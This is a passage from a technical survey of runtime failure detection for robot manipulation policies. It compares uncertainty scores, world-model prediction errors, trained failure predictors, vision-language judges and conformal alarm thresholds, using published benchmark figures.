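With the simple threshold, raising an alarm when either signal crossed it caught every failure but also raised a false alarm in 95% of successful rollouts. Requiring both signals gave a balanced accuracy of 0.78. Unlike the simple threshold, the conformal band has a conformal guarantee on false alarms for each signal, though only for successful rollouts in familiar conditions. When both signals were required, the band reached the same balanced accuracy but missed 28% of failures.

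Römer and colleagues suggest accepting either signal, with the constant threshold, where a failure could endanger people. That is sensible in principle, but a robot that stops in 95% of its successful attempts is of little use. If both signals are required, a failure goes unnoticed when either score stays low. For example, FIPER can't raise an alarm if the dropped white mug looks familiar throughout, however scattered the proposed actions are.

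### Affordable estimates for VLAs

Several methods from 2026 try to measure epistemic uncertainty in VLAs without training a set of large models from scratch. Römer, Seeliger and colleagues start with one pretrained policy and fine-tune it twice on the same data in a different order. The policies they study use flow matching, in which the network turns random noise into an action chunk in small steps. At each step, it computes a velocity, the direction and amount by which to change the unfinished chunk. The monitor gives both copies the same unfinished chunk *x_s* and compares their velocities:

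*score = average of [ s/(1 − s) · ‖v₁(x_s) − v₂(x_s)‖² ]*

Here *s* rises from 0 for pure noise towards 1 for a finished chunk, so later disagreements count more. Both copies work on the same unfinished chunk, so a random draw of left or right does not by itself register as disagreement.

The method's balanced accuracy averaged 0.72 over two simulated benchmarks and a set of real tasks, compared with 0.64 for logpZO, the best of the other methods. It was 0.73 on hardware, where an FR3 arm placed a bowl on a plate, stacked bowls and put a toy brick in a drawer, with unfamiliar objects such as fruit in the background. Four copies raised the hardware figure to 0.78 but added 251 milliseconds to each round of planning, compared with 89 for two copies. A faster version, which used one model and a second set of weights made by adding random noise to the first, added 29 milliseconds and scored 0.68.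 STAC and action-chunk entropy scored 14 to 25 points below that on these rollouts, or around chance, so their good results with small, single-task policies may not carry over to VLAs.

Lee and Har (2026), in *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models*, develop the idea of altering the weights. They add a small random change to selected weight matrices:

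*ΔW = (σ/√d) A Bᵀ*

*A* and *B* are narrow matrices of random numbers, *d* is the input size of the weight matrix, and σ sets the strength of the change. *A* and *B* need far less storage than a full copy of the weights. The monitor compares the original model with four altered versions, all starting from the same noise, and uses the variance of their actions as its score. If the training data firmly determine the right action, small changes to the weights should have little effect on it.

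In 6,000 simulated rollouts with altered scenes, Lee and Har's method had an average AUROC of 0.866, compared with 0.843 for action-chunk entropy and 0.814 for the variance of actions sampled from one model. They also trained a real arm to put a green cup in a box and tested it with a black cup. In 50 rollouts, 30 successful and 20 failed, their method had an AUROC of 0.862, compared with 0.948 for random network distillation. Every test rollout used the black cup, so the novelty score from random network distillation must have reflected something besides the new colour.

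The method needs no further training of the policy, but someone has to choose σ. Lee and Har chose it for the real arm using 20 successful and 10 failed rollouts. The best value was 0.1, whereas they had used 0.6 in simulation. At 0.3, the AUROC on the real arm fell to 0.40, which is worse than chance, so a manufacturer without recorded failures could easily pick a harmful setting.

A still cheaper approach leaves the policy alone and measures how well its training data cover the current situation. Keller, Bloße and colleagues (2026), in *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies*, store features *Z* from the training demonstrations and compute

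*u(z) = k(z, z) − k(z, Z)(K + λI)⁻¹ k(Z, z)*

The function *k* measures similarity, from 1 for identical features down towards 0 for distant ones. The matrix *K* holds the similarities among the stored features, and λ is a small constant. With a single stored example and a negligible λ, the uncertainty is 1 − *k*², so a similarity of 0.9 gives 0.19 and a similarity of 0.5 gives 0.75. The formula comes from a theory of epistemic uncertainty, but the result is much like the feature distances used to measure novelty.

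In simulation with a small VLA, this score predicted which tasks the policy would fail about as well as a two-model ensemble did, with up to about 50 times less computing time. However, counting each task's demonstrations worked at least as well. Within a single task, the new scores and the ensembles predicted failure from the starting observation with an AUROC of only 0.54 to 0.61. This was low partly because 44% of the variation in outcomes was between repeated runs of the same starting situation, which no score computed at the start could predict. When the researchers altered images and instructions, the AUROC rose to between 0.75 and 0.79.

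The same method can score each input separately. When the robot's reported gripper position was wrong by 3 cm, a score for the position reading alone detected every case, while scores for the whole policy did no better, or only slightly better, than chance. Separate scores could therefore help a technician find the faulty sensor.

Rao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Flow-Matching Uncertainty*, need neither a second model nor stored features. In an ideal flow-matching policy that is certain of its action, the path from noise to action is a straight line. Their score measures how much the path bends, using velocities *v_t* that the policy has already computed over *T* steps:

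*bend = T · Σₜ ‖v_t − v_{t−1}‖ / Σₜ ‖v_t‖*

In simulation, the rank correlation between how much the path bends and the spread of repeatedly sampled actions ranged from 0.38 to 0.83. This score takes almost no extra compute, but it doesn't distinguish between two kinds of uncertainty, because the path bends both when several actions are good and when the input is unfamiliar.

Some VLAs, including OpenVLA, instead choose actions from a list of discrete tokens and give each token a probability, so a monitor can compute entropy directly. *Shifting Uncertainty to Critical Moments* (2026) warns against averaging entropy over a whole rollout, because failed attempts can have low entropy for most steps, with only brief spikes near the start of the failure. Its method keeps the highest values within a moving window.

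### A policy that is confidently and consistently wrong

Suppose someone moves the dishwasher rack, and the robot keeps lowering plates to where the rack used to be. All the sampled action chunks lead to the same empty spot, so their variance and entropy are low. Each new plan agrees with the last, so STAC does not flag the failure. The path from noise to action may also be nearly straight, so measuring its curvature may not reveal the failure either. FIPER misses it too, even if the moved rack makes the image unfamiliar, because it requires high entropy as well as novelty.

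Agia and colleagues tested this kind of failure in simulated scenes, altered so that the policy mostly failed in a consistent way. STAC detected only 44% of the failures. Adding the vision-language model raised the detection rate to 93%, but also raised the false-alarm rate by 7 percentage points. The vision-language model may also detect the failure late, since it can see that the plates are not in the rack but perhaps only after the first one has fallen.

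Ensembles and altered weights are more likely to give an early warning, since different versions of the policy may respond differently to the moved rack. Lee and Har show a simulated case in which a policy picked up a bowl and put it where the plate had been during training. Their score crossed its threshold before the task failed. But in another set of simulated tasks with moved objects, where the policy succeeded 21% of the time, their score's AUROC was only 0.64. Action-chunk entropy had an AUROC of 0.43 and sampled variance 0.48, both slightly worse than chance.

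Several versions of a policy can also share a mistake. If the rack never moved in the demonstrations, every version may have learned to release the plate at the same fixed position. Keller and colleagues note that ensemble members often converge to similar solutions, and in that case their agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

Imitation learning is part of the cause. *CalVLA* (2026) points out that a robot can keep issuing confident actions after a missed grasp, because copying demonstrations does not teach a policy whether its behaviour will succeed. It therefore trains the policy further on the outcomes of attempts, so that the probabilities it assigns to actions also reflect the chance of success. That might help with the missed mug or the moved rack, but not with the sealed tin, where the policy's actions may be consistent and every version of the policy may agree.

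## Using a learned dynamics model's prediction errors

A monitor can also check whether the robot's actions have their usual effects. To do this, it uses a world model, a learned model that predicts what the robot will observe next, given its actions. At each step, the model receives the current state *s_t* and the chosen action *a_t*. The monitor then compares the prediction with what actually happens, and the difference is called the residual:

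*ŝ_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t), r_t = d(ŝ_{t+1}, s_{t+1})*

The state can be sensor readings, images, or a compressed version of these called a latent state, which is similar to the features used to compute novelty scores. The function *d* is a distance, such as the average absolute difference.

### A heavy mug that looks familiar

Suppose the kitchen robot learned to lift empty mugs of about 350 g, and someone leaves 300 g of water in one. The camera views the mug from the side, so the image looks familiar and the policy outputs its usual movements. The robot tries to lift the mug 5 cm. The monitor divides each prediction error by its average size in successful lifts to put height and force on the same scale.

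| Quantity | Predicted | Observed | Usual error | Scaled error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Height of the gripper | 5.0 cm | 4.6 cm | 0.2 cm | 2 |
| Load on the wrist | 3.4 N | 6.4 N | 0.3 N | 10 |

The average scaled error is 6, compared with about 1 for an ordinary lift, so a threshold of 3 would raise an alarm. Without the force sensor, the error would be only 2 and the monitor would miss the problem. *MAIA* (Qiao, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) similarly notes that cameras give only indirect evidence of force, friction and resistance.

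Besides thresholding the prediction error, a monitor can use a world model to score the predicted future before the robot acts, or look for signs of failure in the model's internal state. Thresholding needs only recordings of normal operation, but the other two methods usually also need examples of failures or human interventions.

### Thresholding the prediction error

DreamerV3 is a reinforcement-learning method that trains a policy and a world model together. Developers usually discard the world model after training, but Domberg and Schildbach (2025), in *World Models for Anomaly Detection during Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Inference*, kept it running as a monitor. At every step, the model predicted the next 16 steps, and the monitor averaged the prediction errors once those steps had happened. When they tripled the gear ratio of a simulated arm's elbow, the average error rose from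 about 0.4 to 1.0. They also hit a real 600 g quadcopter with a broomstick as it flew around a one-metre square. The error peaked clearly at the blow, although it fluctuated more throughout the flight than in simulation. The quadcopter demonstration was a single flight, so it doesn't provide a detection or false-alarm rate.

In a follow-up, *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback*, Domberg and Schildbach (2026) used residuals to decide when a robot should retrain. They tracked one residual for observations and another for reward, the number the policy is trained to maximise. If either moved more than three standard deviations from its recent average, the robot began retraining both its policy and its world model. When they transferred a policy from simulation to a real model car, the observation residual rose sharply. The car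 drove jerkily and crashed, then became stable after about eight minutes of retraining.

The researchers then put socks on the car's rear wheels. The car sometimes spun out in corners and its reward fell by about 20%, but the average observation residual barely changed. The error in predicted turning speed did peak, so averaging over all the sensor readings probably hid the problem. A separate threshold for each reading would help here, but each added threshold could cause more false alarms. Retraining a validated robot also raises a problem, because the maker's test results apply only to the old policy.

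Zhou, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *PATCH*, keep the residual local instead of averaging it over the whole scene. Their monitor works on small patches of an overhead image:

1. It uses the planned action chunk to mark the part of the image that the gripper will pass through.
2. It predicts the features of each patch and scores how unlikely the observed features are.
3. It discounts patches where the robot's own arm or a held object explains the change.
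4. It raises an alarm only if high scores persist in the robot's path.

The researchers tested PATCH on 400 short recordings from two real arms, one folding a towel and the other placing a cup on a rack. The monitor was supposed to react only to a lasting obstruction in the robot's path. The table shows how often it raised an alarm as each component was added.

| Version | Clutter outside the path | Brief obstruction | Lasting obstruction |
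|---|---|---|---|
| Feature changes anywhere in the image | 12% | 97% | 98% |
| Only changes in the robot's path | 4% | 91% | 97% |
| With predictions based on the robot's actions | 5% | 31% | 94% |
| Full PATCH, with steps 3 and 4 | 4% | 7% | 97% |

In 20 live trials, PATCH signalled correctly in 18, and the robot completed its task in 17. With a monitor modelled on FIPER, the robot completed its task in only 6 trials, mainly because the monitor often failed to detect that the path was clear again. PATCH took 18 milliseconds per frame, fast enough for a policy running at 30 steps per second.

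These results depend on fixed, calibrated cameras and on what the researchers counted as harmless. They counted alarms for brief obstructions as mistakes, even when the obstruction was a hand reaching into the work area. That makes sense for avoiding needless pauses while folding towels, but a robot near people would need another way to detect the hand. Discounting held objects could also cause the detector to miss a mug slipping in the gripper.

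A monitor can also use the world model's own uncertainty. In *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026), Ward, Ho and colleagues compared this uncertainty with prediction error on recordings of a two-armed robot handling data-centre cables. The uncertainty, measured as the predicted spread of future states, detected 95% of failures, while prediction error detected 88%. Both had false-alarm rates of about 12%. They suggest that prediction error can be low by chance even in an unfamiliar situation. The test had only nine failures and seven normal runs, and a technician was steering the robot remotely, so it is weak evidence of how the signals compare for learned policies.

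### Scoring the future before the robot acts

Liu, Dass and colleagues (2023), in *Model-Based Runtime Monitoring with Interactive Imitation Learning*, built an early monitor of this kind. Their model generated 200 possible ten-step futures from the current state. The monitor first checked whether these futures were far from the demonstrations. If not, a classifier estimated whether they would lead to failure. The researchers trained the classifier on moments just before a person had stepped in, so they did not have to let the robot fail.

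After three rounds of deployment and retraining, the system succeeded in 92.5% of attempts at packing coffee pods and 82.9% at assembling gears on real hardware. ThriftyDAgger, which also asks for human help, succeeded in 57.5% and 70.0% of attempts, respectively, with a similar number of interventions. All these figures include human help.

When a robot's planned actions include closing the gripper, the model in *ContactGuard* (Zheng, Johnson-Roberson and Zhi, 2026) predicts the latent state shortly after contact, and a simple classifier estimates the chance of failure. If the chance is too high, the robot stops before it touches the object. The paper reports 50 live attempts for each of four kinds of object. For cups, the monitor caught 88% of failures and wrongly stopped 8% of good grasps. For boxes, it caught every failure but stopped 25% of good grasps, and for towels it caught 76% of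 failures.

The prediction adds information that the current view lacks. On the same recordings, a classifier using only the current latent state had an AUROC of 0.83 for cups, compared with 0.96 for ContactGuard. For boxes and towels, however, a direct linear predictor was within 0.01 of ContactGuard, so the world model was not always worth using.

Qiao and colleagues' system, MAIA, predicts forces as well as images. They recorded 2,852 attempts at 18 tasks on a real Franka arm with a force sensor at the wrist, and marked when each anomaly began. MAIA's balanced accuracy was 0.77 on familiar tasks and 0.71 on new ones after training on ten examples of each. Using its predictions to choose between possible actions raised the success rate from 52.6% to 61.5%.

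### Reading failure signals from the model's internal state

*Foresight* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives recent images and the planned action chunk to V-JEPA 2-AC, a world model pretrained on internet video. A second network uses the sequence of predicted latent states to estimate whether the attempt will fail, without comparing the predictions with outcomes. The researchers trained this network on attempts labelled only as successes or failures, without marking when anything went wrong.

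Foresight was tested on tabletop tasks with a small ReactorX-200 arm and on picking up toys with a Franka arm. The table gives the AUROC.

| Robot and policy | Foresight | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| ReactorX-200, ACT | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| ReactorX-200, π0.5 | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| ReactorX-200, SmolVLA | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| Franka, GR00T N1.5 | 0.89 | 0.88 |

The order of events was essential, since an object on the table may be normal before a grasp but a sign of failure after one. A version that evaluated each moment separately scored between 0.50 and 0.59, close to chance.

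Foresight needs no access to the policy's internals, but a detector trained on one policy may not work on another. A detector trained on π0.5 had an AUROC of 0.94 on ACT, while one trained on ACT had an AUROC of only 0.56 on π0.5. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because π0.5 sometimes recovers from a missed grasp, and a detector trained without examples of recovery may classify it as a failure. They also warn that the world model is hard to run on board a robot because it is slow and needs a lot of computation.

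*FARM* (Pei, Luo and colleagues, 2026) leaves the world model unchanged and trains only a small network of 33,985 parameters to read its internal state. In simulation, the network's AUROC was 0.84 on familiar tasks and 0.66 on new ones. On 778 recorded attempts by a real Franka arm, the same network scored 0.52, barely above chance. Retraining it on labelled attempts from that robot raised the score to 0.76.

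FARM scored higher on two other real arms after retraining (0.96 and 0.83), but those scores came from the end of each attempt, when a failure may already be obvious. The simulated tests are better evidence of early warning because they also measured FARM partway through. Its AUROC was 0.75 after a quarter of the evaluation period and 0.82 after three quarters. Reading the internal state takes 0.23 milliseconds, not counting the time to run the world model.

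### Does a high prediction error mean an unreliable policy?

Domberg and Schildbach assume that a situation unfamiliar to their world model will also be unfamiliar to their policy, because both learned from the same data. They caution that the world model's prediction error is not a direct measure of safety.

Harmless events can also be hard to predict. Water running from a kitchen tap never looks quite the same twice, so it may keep the prediction error high while the robot loads plates without trouble. *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims* (Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev, 2026) reports a more basic problem in a general video model. In its simulations, a ball either stopped at the height of a platform or fell past it. The model's average error was higher when the ball stopped, whether or not the platform was there, so a ball passing through a solid platform produced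 a lower error on average than one landing on it. A fixed threshold wrongly flagged about 69% of the physically possible clips.

That model did not receive a robot's actions, and having them should make prediction easier. In *No Gaussian Required* (2026), swapping in the wrong actions or an impossible jump raised the error of action-based models by a factor of ten to a thousand. But these changes were much cruder than a heavy mug. Hristov and colleagues also found that action-based models reacted to harmless colour changes. In one of the simulated tasks in *Two Actions from One State* (2026), an existing model reacted about equally when an object changed colour and when one jumped to a new place. A model trained to compare the results of different actions distinguished the two much better.

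PATCH offers two answers to the running water. It ignores the tap if the tap is outside the robot's path, and it predicts a spread σ as well as a mean μ for each feature *z*. Leaving out a constant, the score for one feature is

*e = (z − μ)² / (2σ²) + ln σ*

An error of 2 scores 7.3 if σ is 0.5, but 1.2 if σ is 2. If the training recordings included running water, the model can learn a large σ for those patches, so splashing raises the score very little. Ward and colleagues instead treat a large σ as a reason for an alarm, so running water could still cause false alarms in their monitor. In one of their recordings, uncertainty also rose during grasp attempts that were not failures.

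A second objection is that the world model may generalise better than the policy. If the policy lowers a plate to where the rack used to be, a good world model may correctly predict that the plate will fall and break, so the residual stays low. Training both models on the same data makes this less likely but does not rule it out. The car with socks on its wheels also shows that a policy can have trouble while the average residual hardly changes.

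The best way to handle accurately predicted failures is to score the predicted outcome instead of the prediction error, so that predicting a falling plate gives the robot a reason to stop. This works only if the prediction is right. *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (2026) describes how models can generate plausible but unrealistic futures outside their training data. *Bounding Distributional Shifts in World Modeling through Novelty Detection* (Jing and Boularias, 2025) addresses this problem by making a planner avoid actions whose predicted results look unfamiliar. This improved results in simulation, but it also biases the robot against unfamiliar states that may be harmless, such as a scene with an unfamiliar orange mug.

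The third objection is that a robot can measure a prediction error only after the event. Averaging lengthens the delay. The model car compared predictions over 15 steps at 20 steps per second, so the complete score for any moment was available only 0.75 seconds later. *World-Coherent Decoding* (2026) tries to avoid this delay by using past mismatches to estimate how reliable the next prediction will be. Some warnings do come early enough to act on. ContactGuard can stop a grasp before contact, and MAIA's median warning on familiar tasks came 28 steps, or about 0.9 seconds, before the anomaly.

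Prediction can't fully replace the residual, because some causes of trouble are hidden until the robot acts. Before the gripper lifts the heavy mug, neither the image nor the force readings show that there is water inside. The residual shows it once the mug's weight is on the wrist, which may still be early enough for the robot to put the mug down.

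## Predictors trained on recorded successes and failures

A failure predictor learns from recorded attempts labelled as successes or failures. It estimates whether the current attempt will fail, not whether the scene is unfamiliar. Suppose the maker of the kitchen robot records the robot lifting a mug safely 30 times and dropping one 30 times. From these recordings, a predictor can learn that a low grip usually ends in a drop, even when the image looks ordinary. If both groups include mugs of several colours, it can also learn that colour makes no difference. In principle, it could predict the white mug's drop without raising an alarm over the orange one.

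Foresight and FARM already apply this idea to the internal state of a world model. The predictors below use features that the VLA computes anyway, so they need no second large model, but the robot has to fail many times before the maker can train them.

### SAFE: a small network on the policy's features

*SAFE* takes the feature vector *e_t* from the VLA's last layer at each step and turns it into a failure score. The researchers built two versions. The first is a small network *g* that examines each step separately and adds up the results:

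*s_t = σ(g(e₁)) + … + σ(g(e_t))*

The function σ maps each output to a value between 0 and 1, so the score *s_t* after *t* steps lies between 0 and *t*. Training minimises the sum of *t − s_t* over a failed rollout and the sum of *s_t* over a successful one. If the values of σ over three steps are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9, the scores are 0.1, 0.2 and 1.1. The loss is 4.6 if the rollout failed and 1.4 if it succeeded.

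The second version is an LSTM, a network with a memory of earlier steps, whose score always lies between 0 and 1. Its loss is the usual one for yes-or-no predictions, with *y* = 1 for a failed rollout and 0 for a successful one:

*L = −Σₜ [ y log s_t + (1 − y) log(1 − s_t) ]*

Both networks have only one or two layers, to limit overfitting. They typically train in less than a minute and add less than a millisecond to each planning step.

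The researchers used recordings of some tasks (seen) for training and kept other tasks (unseen) for testing. They ran three VLAs in simulation and one, π0-FAST, on a real Franka arm. The real arm performed 13 tasks, such as closing a door, stacking blocks and unfolding a cloth, with 30 successful and 30 failed attempts at each. Three of the 13 were unseen, and the researchers repeated the test with five random selections of unseen tasks. The table gives the AUROC.

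| Method | Simulation, seen | Simulation, unseen | Real arm, seen | Real arm, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *SAFE*, step by step | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.64 |
| *SAFE*, LSTM | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.59 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| logpZO | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| Random network distillation | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.46 |

On unseen simulated tasks, the step-by-step version averaged 0.780, compared with 0.739 for nearest-neighbour distance, the best of the other methods. The other methods in the table also used failure data, since the researchers scored each observation relative to successes and relative to failures, then subtracted the second score from the first. Even so, random network distillation and logpZO clearly overfit. Each lost about 9 points between seen and unseen tasks in simulation and more on the real arm, where random network distillation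 did worse than chance on unseen tasks.

On the real arm, however, the step-by-step version of *SAFE* fell further than either of them, from 0.87 to 0.64. It led the next-best method by about 4 points, less than the typical variation between choices of unseen tasks. *SAFE* suggests that the real tasks were more varied, so their failures had less in common. The balance of the data may also have mattered. In simulation, some tasks failed much more often than others, so a detector could gain by recognising difficult tasks. This didn't help on the real arm, where each task had 30 successes and 30 failures.

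Predictors could also use elapsed time as a shortcut. The LIBERO simulator stops an attempt as soon as it succeeds, while failures run to the time limit, so elapsed time alone could separate the two perfectly. *SAFE* therefore cut all attempts at each LIBERO task to the length of the shortest one. *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026) shows why such precautions are needed. When it restricted detectors to the first five planning steps, which every attempt reached, their AUROCs were only 0.44 to 0.63, though some of that weakness is unavoidable because little may have gone wrong so early.

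### Which part of a failed attempt is the failure?

If a robot grips a carrot well but misses the bowl, *SAFE* still labels the grip as part of a failure. In *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, Park, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that this teaches the predictor to treat normal actions as signs of failure. Marking the moment of failure in every recording would take a lot of work, so their method, Hide-and-Seek, finds that moment using only a label for whether the whole attempt succeeded or failed.

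The first part of the method compares a failed attempt with a successful one. Training pushes the highest score in the failed attempt above the highest score in the successful one by a margin *m*:

*L₁ = max(0, m − max s_failed + max s_successful)*

The second part works within the failed attempt. It takes the step where the score rises most sharply as the start of the failure, then pushes the average score from that step onwards above the average before it:

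*L₂ = max(0, m′ − average after + average before)*

Suppose the scores are 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.7 in a failed attempt and peak at 0.3 in a successful one. With *m* = 1, the first loss is 1 − 0.8 + 0.3 = 0.5, so training continues to push the two peaks apart. The failed attempt's scores rise most sharply at the fourth step, averaging 0.13 before it and 0.75 from then on. The difference of 0.62 exceeds *m′* = 0.5, so the second loss is zero.

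Park and colleagues checked the estimated starting points by having GPT-5.2 mark when each failure began in the videos. Four researchers agreed with 91% of its marks. In attempts by OpenVLA, the sharpest rise came 42% of the way through on average, and GPT-5.2's marks averaged 40%.

The method was tested in two simulators, LIBERO and VLABench, and on a real xArm 6 robot arm. The table gives balanced accuracy on unseen tasks.

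| Test | Hide-and-Seek | *SAFE*, step by step | Best novelty or uncertainty score |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO, OpenVLA | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.67 |
| LIBERO, π0 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| VLABench, π0.5 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Real arm, cubes | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| Real arm, kitchen objects | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.84 |

The results on the real arm look far better than those in the *SAFE* study, but the unseen tasks were much more similar to the seen ones. Each group had four tasks, with one held out at a time. A detector might be trained on putting a yellow cube in a container, then tested on a green cube. The kitchen tasks all involved a bowl and either a carrot or a toy duck. On VLABench, where the tasks varied more, the method was hardly better than nearest-neighbour distance.

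Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues take nearly the opposite view of the labels in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026). Their predictor, VLA-TuG, treats every step before the failure as a warning sign and ignores every step after it. They argue that images of a mug already on the floor teach a predictor to recognise past failures rather than imminent ones. A vision-language model marked the failure times for about one cent per failed attempt, which weakens the argument that such labels cost too much.

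The disagreement arises partly because Hide-and-Seek is meant to raise an alarm near the start of a failure, while VLA-TuG is meant to raise it beforehand. *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (2026) provides some support for concentrating on earlier steps. It found that gradual rises in predicted failure probability were more informative than sudden jumps, 83% of which came after the policy's estimated chance of recovery had fallen to 10% or less.

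Podolinsky and colleagues also made the unseen tasks progressively less familiar, holding out individual tasks, then new combinations of familiar elements, then whole skills such as pushing a button. On hardware, they recorded 399 attempts at eight tasks by a Kinova arm. They counted a failure as detected only if the alarm came no later than the failure itself, and averaged the detection rate over false-alarm rates from 0 to 40%. A detector that gave each attempt a random score at the start would get about 20% on this measure.

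| Test | VLA-TuG | *SAFE*, LSTM | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, new task | 40.2% | 40.4% | 30.6% |
| Simulation, new combination | 47.0% | 41.2% | 22.3% |
| Simulation, new skill | 39.0% | 30.1% | 15.9% |
| Real arm, seen tasks | 47.6% | 44.5% | 43.0% |
| Real arm, new task | 25.8% | 25.1% | 19.6% |

On seen simulated tasks, all three methods scored between 62% and 72% in the matching tests. The Mahalanobis distance, again computed from both successes and failures, did as well there as the trained predictors, but on new skills it fell below random guessing, while the predictors kept more of their accuracy. On new tasks with the real arm, neither predictor was much better than guessing. That result is noisy because each test had only 12 to 14 successful attempts for setting thresholds, but it agrees with the low AUROC on the Franka arm.

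### Vision-language models as judges

A vision-language model, such as the one in Sentinel, can judge an attempt from video without access to the policy's features or any training on the robot's failures. Developers also use these models to label recordings, so a wrong judgment can become a wrong label in the training data for the next predictor or policy.

*FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested thirteen of these judges on 2,197 finished attempts from 14 public sources, 12 of them real. Six were general-purpose models, two were models for robot work and five were specialised failure detectors. The best, Gemini 3 Flash, averaged a balanced accuracy of 0.77. Google released that model in 2025, so newer ones may do better.

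The specialised detectors scored between 0.50 and 0.63. All five scored lower than the general models they were built from, although two almost matched them. One reason is that developers often test a detector on data much like its training data. Guardian, for example, scored higher than its original model on its developers' own two test sets but lower on average across the other eleven.

Unbalanced test data can also make a useless detector look accurate. RoboFAC-7B had a published accuracy of 80.6%, but about 80% of the attempts in that test were failures, so labelling every attempt a failure would have scored about the same. On a balanced sample from the same source, it labelled all 30 failures and 28 of the 30 successes as failures, which gave it a balanced accuracy of 0.53.

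The better judges were most reliable when the outcome depended on which object had moved and where. They did poorly when it depended on contact, such as whether a peg was fully inserted or a gripper had closed on anything. None exceeded 0.60 on precise assembly. This may help explain why Sentinel's vision-language model did well at judging whether a robot had pushed a chair under a table, an outcome that is easy to see.

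Navasardyan and colleagues also read the written reasoning of Gemma-4-31B-it, the second-best judge on average, and found that it tended to judge unclear cases as successes. In one video, an apple fell on the way to a bowl and never reappeared, but the model's reasoning placed it in the bowl. In another, grapes appeared to be in the gripper in one camera view but were on the table in two others, and the model answered "success". Its wrong answers came with longer reasoning than its right ones, so more reasoning is unlikely to be a simple fix. The reading was informal and covered a small share of the errors.

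Cropping the video to the area that decides the outcome raised Gemini's balanced accuracy by 2.3 points. It corrected 223 wrong verdicts but made 160 correct ones wrong. Combining the three best judges by majority vote gave about the same small improvement and roughly tripled the cost.

The benchmark covers only finished attempts, so it doesn't show whether a judge can warn of a failure in progress. Park and colleagues tested that in simulation with Qwen3-VL-8B, a smaller model. Its balanced accuracy was 0.71, compared with 0.84 for Hide-and-Seek. It also took 2.3 seconds per step, which is too slow to warn of a fast failure such as a dropped mug, while Hide-and-Seek took a thousandth of a second.

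### Failures that nobody recorded

The main objection to failure predictors is that recordings can't cover failures nobody foresaw. If the kitchen robot dropped mugs in training but never had a plate stick to its gripper, the predictor has no example of that failure. Novelty detectors such as the one from Seligmann and colleagues don't need such examples.

One argument for these predictors is that failures from different simulated tasks in the *SAFE* study shared a region of the policy's features, or "failure zone". If failing attempts look alike inside the policy, a predictor needs examples of the policy failing, but not of every possible accident.

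But the researchers say the π0-FAST failures mostly looked alike because its actions became unstable and the arm moved into strange positions. OpenVLA tended to freeze or shake instead, and its failures formed small scattered groups. On the real Franka arm, the plots showed no clear separation between failures and successes. The shared features seem to reflect common symptoms, such as freezing or flailing. A predictor may recognise these symptoms in a new task, but a robot that smoothly puts a plate on a hot stove shows none of them.

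The results on unseen tasks support this narrower reply. Predictors transfer to related tasks, sometimes very well, but less so as the tasks become more varied or the required skill changes. *SAFECAST* found that clutter, different lighting and reworded instructions can also reduce their accuracy on familiar tasks.

In the LIBERO tests and on the xArm and Kinova arms, the "unseen" tasks were new to the predictor, but the policy had trained on them. The real Franka test comes closer to a robot outside its validated conditions, because the policy had no further training for the 13 tasks. *SAFE* had an AUROC of only 0.64 in that test.

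All three studies of VLA features held out tasks or skills, not kinds of failure. A more direct test of whether a predictor catches new kinds of failure would remove every drop from the training data and then count how many drops the predictor catches. Holding out a whole skill comes closest to this, because some failures, such as a failed button press, probably occur mainly in tasks that use that skill.

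These predictors are also untested on new robot bodies. *SAFE* trained separate detectors for the two simulated robots in one benchmark because their policies had different internal features. It leaves open whether a detector would work on a different robot or transfer from simulation to hardware. FARM performed near chance on a real arm after training in simulation, which is a reason for caution. *FailBench* is similarly limited because all its attempts come from arms with simple two-fingered grippers working at tables.

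More recordings of the same sort would not teach the predictor to detect new kinds of hazard, because the labels in these studies record only whether the robot completed its task. If the kitchen robot microwaves a sealed tin as instructed, that attempt counts as a success, and training lowers the failure score for similar attempts. For the predictor to flag the tin as a danger, someone must label such attempts as failures even though the robot completed the task.

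## Setting the alarm threshold with conformal prediction

A score can stop a robot only once someone has chosen a threshold for it, and a bad threshold can spoil a good score. The numbers themselves offer little guidance, since a novelty score of 40 may be ordinary with one encoder and alarming with another. Engineers could tune the threshold on recorded failures, but often they have none. Conformal prediction sets it from successful rollouts alone, with a stated limit on how often such rollouts will raise an alarm. (Some robots also use it to narrow a planner's options and ask for help if several remain.)

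### From ranks to a threshold

Suppose the maker of the kitchen robot records ten successful rollouts and notes the highest novelty score in each. These ten numbers are enough to set a constant threshold, because a rollout raises an alarm exactly when its highest score exceeds the threshold. The maker sets the threshold to the largest of the ten, and the robot then completes an eleventh successful rollout. If the eleven rollouts are exchangeable, meaning that swapping their order would not change their joint probability, the highest score in the new rollout is equally likely to take any of the eleven places in the ranking. It exceeds the threshold only if it ranks first, so the expected false-alarm rate is 1/11, or 9.1%.

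The same reasoning works for any number *n* of calibration rollouts. Let *S₍ₖ₎* be the *k*-th smallest calibration score. A new score exceeds it only by ranking among the top *n + 1 − k* of all *n + 1* scores. If there are no ties,

*P(Sₙ₊₁ > S₍ₖ₎) = (n + 1 − k) / (n + 1)*

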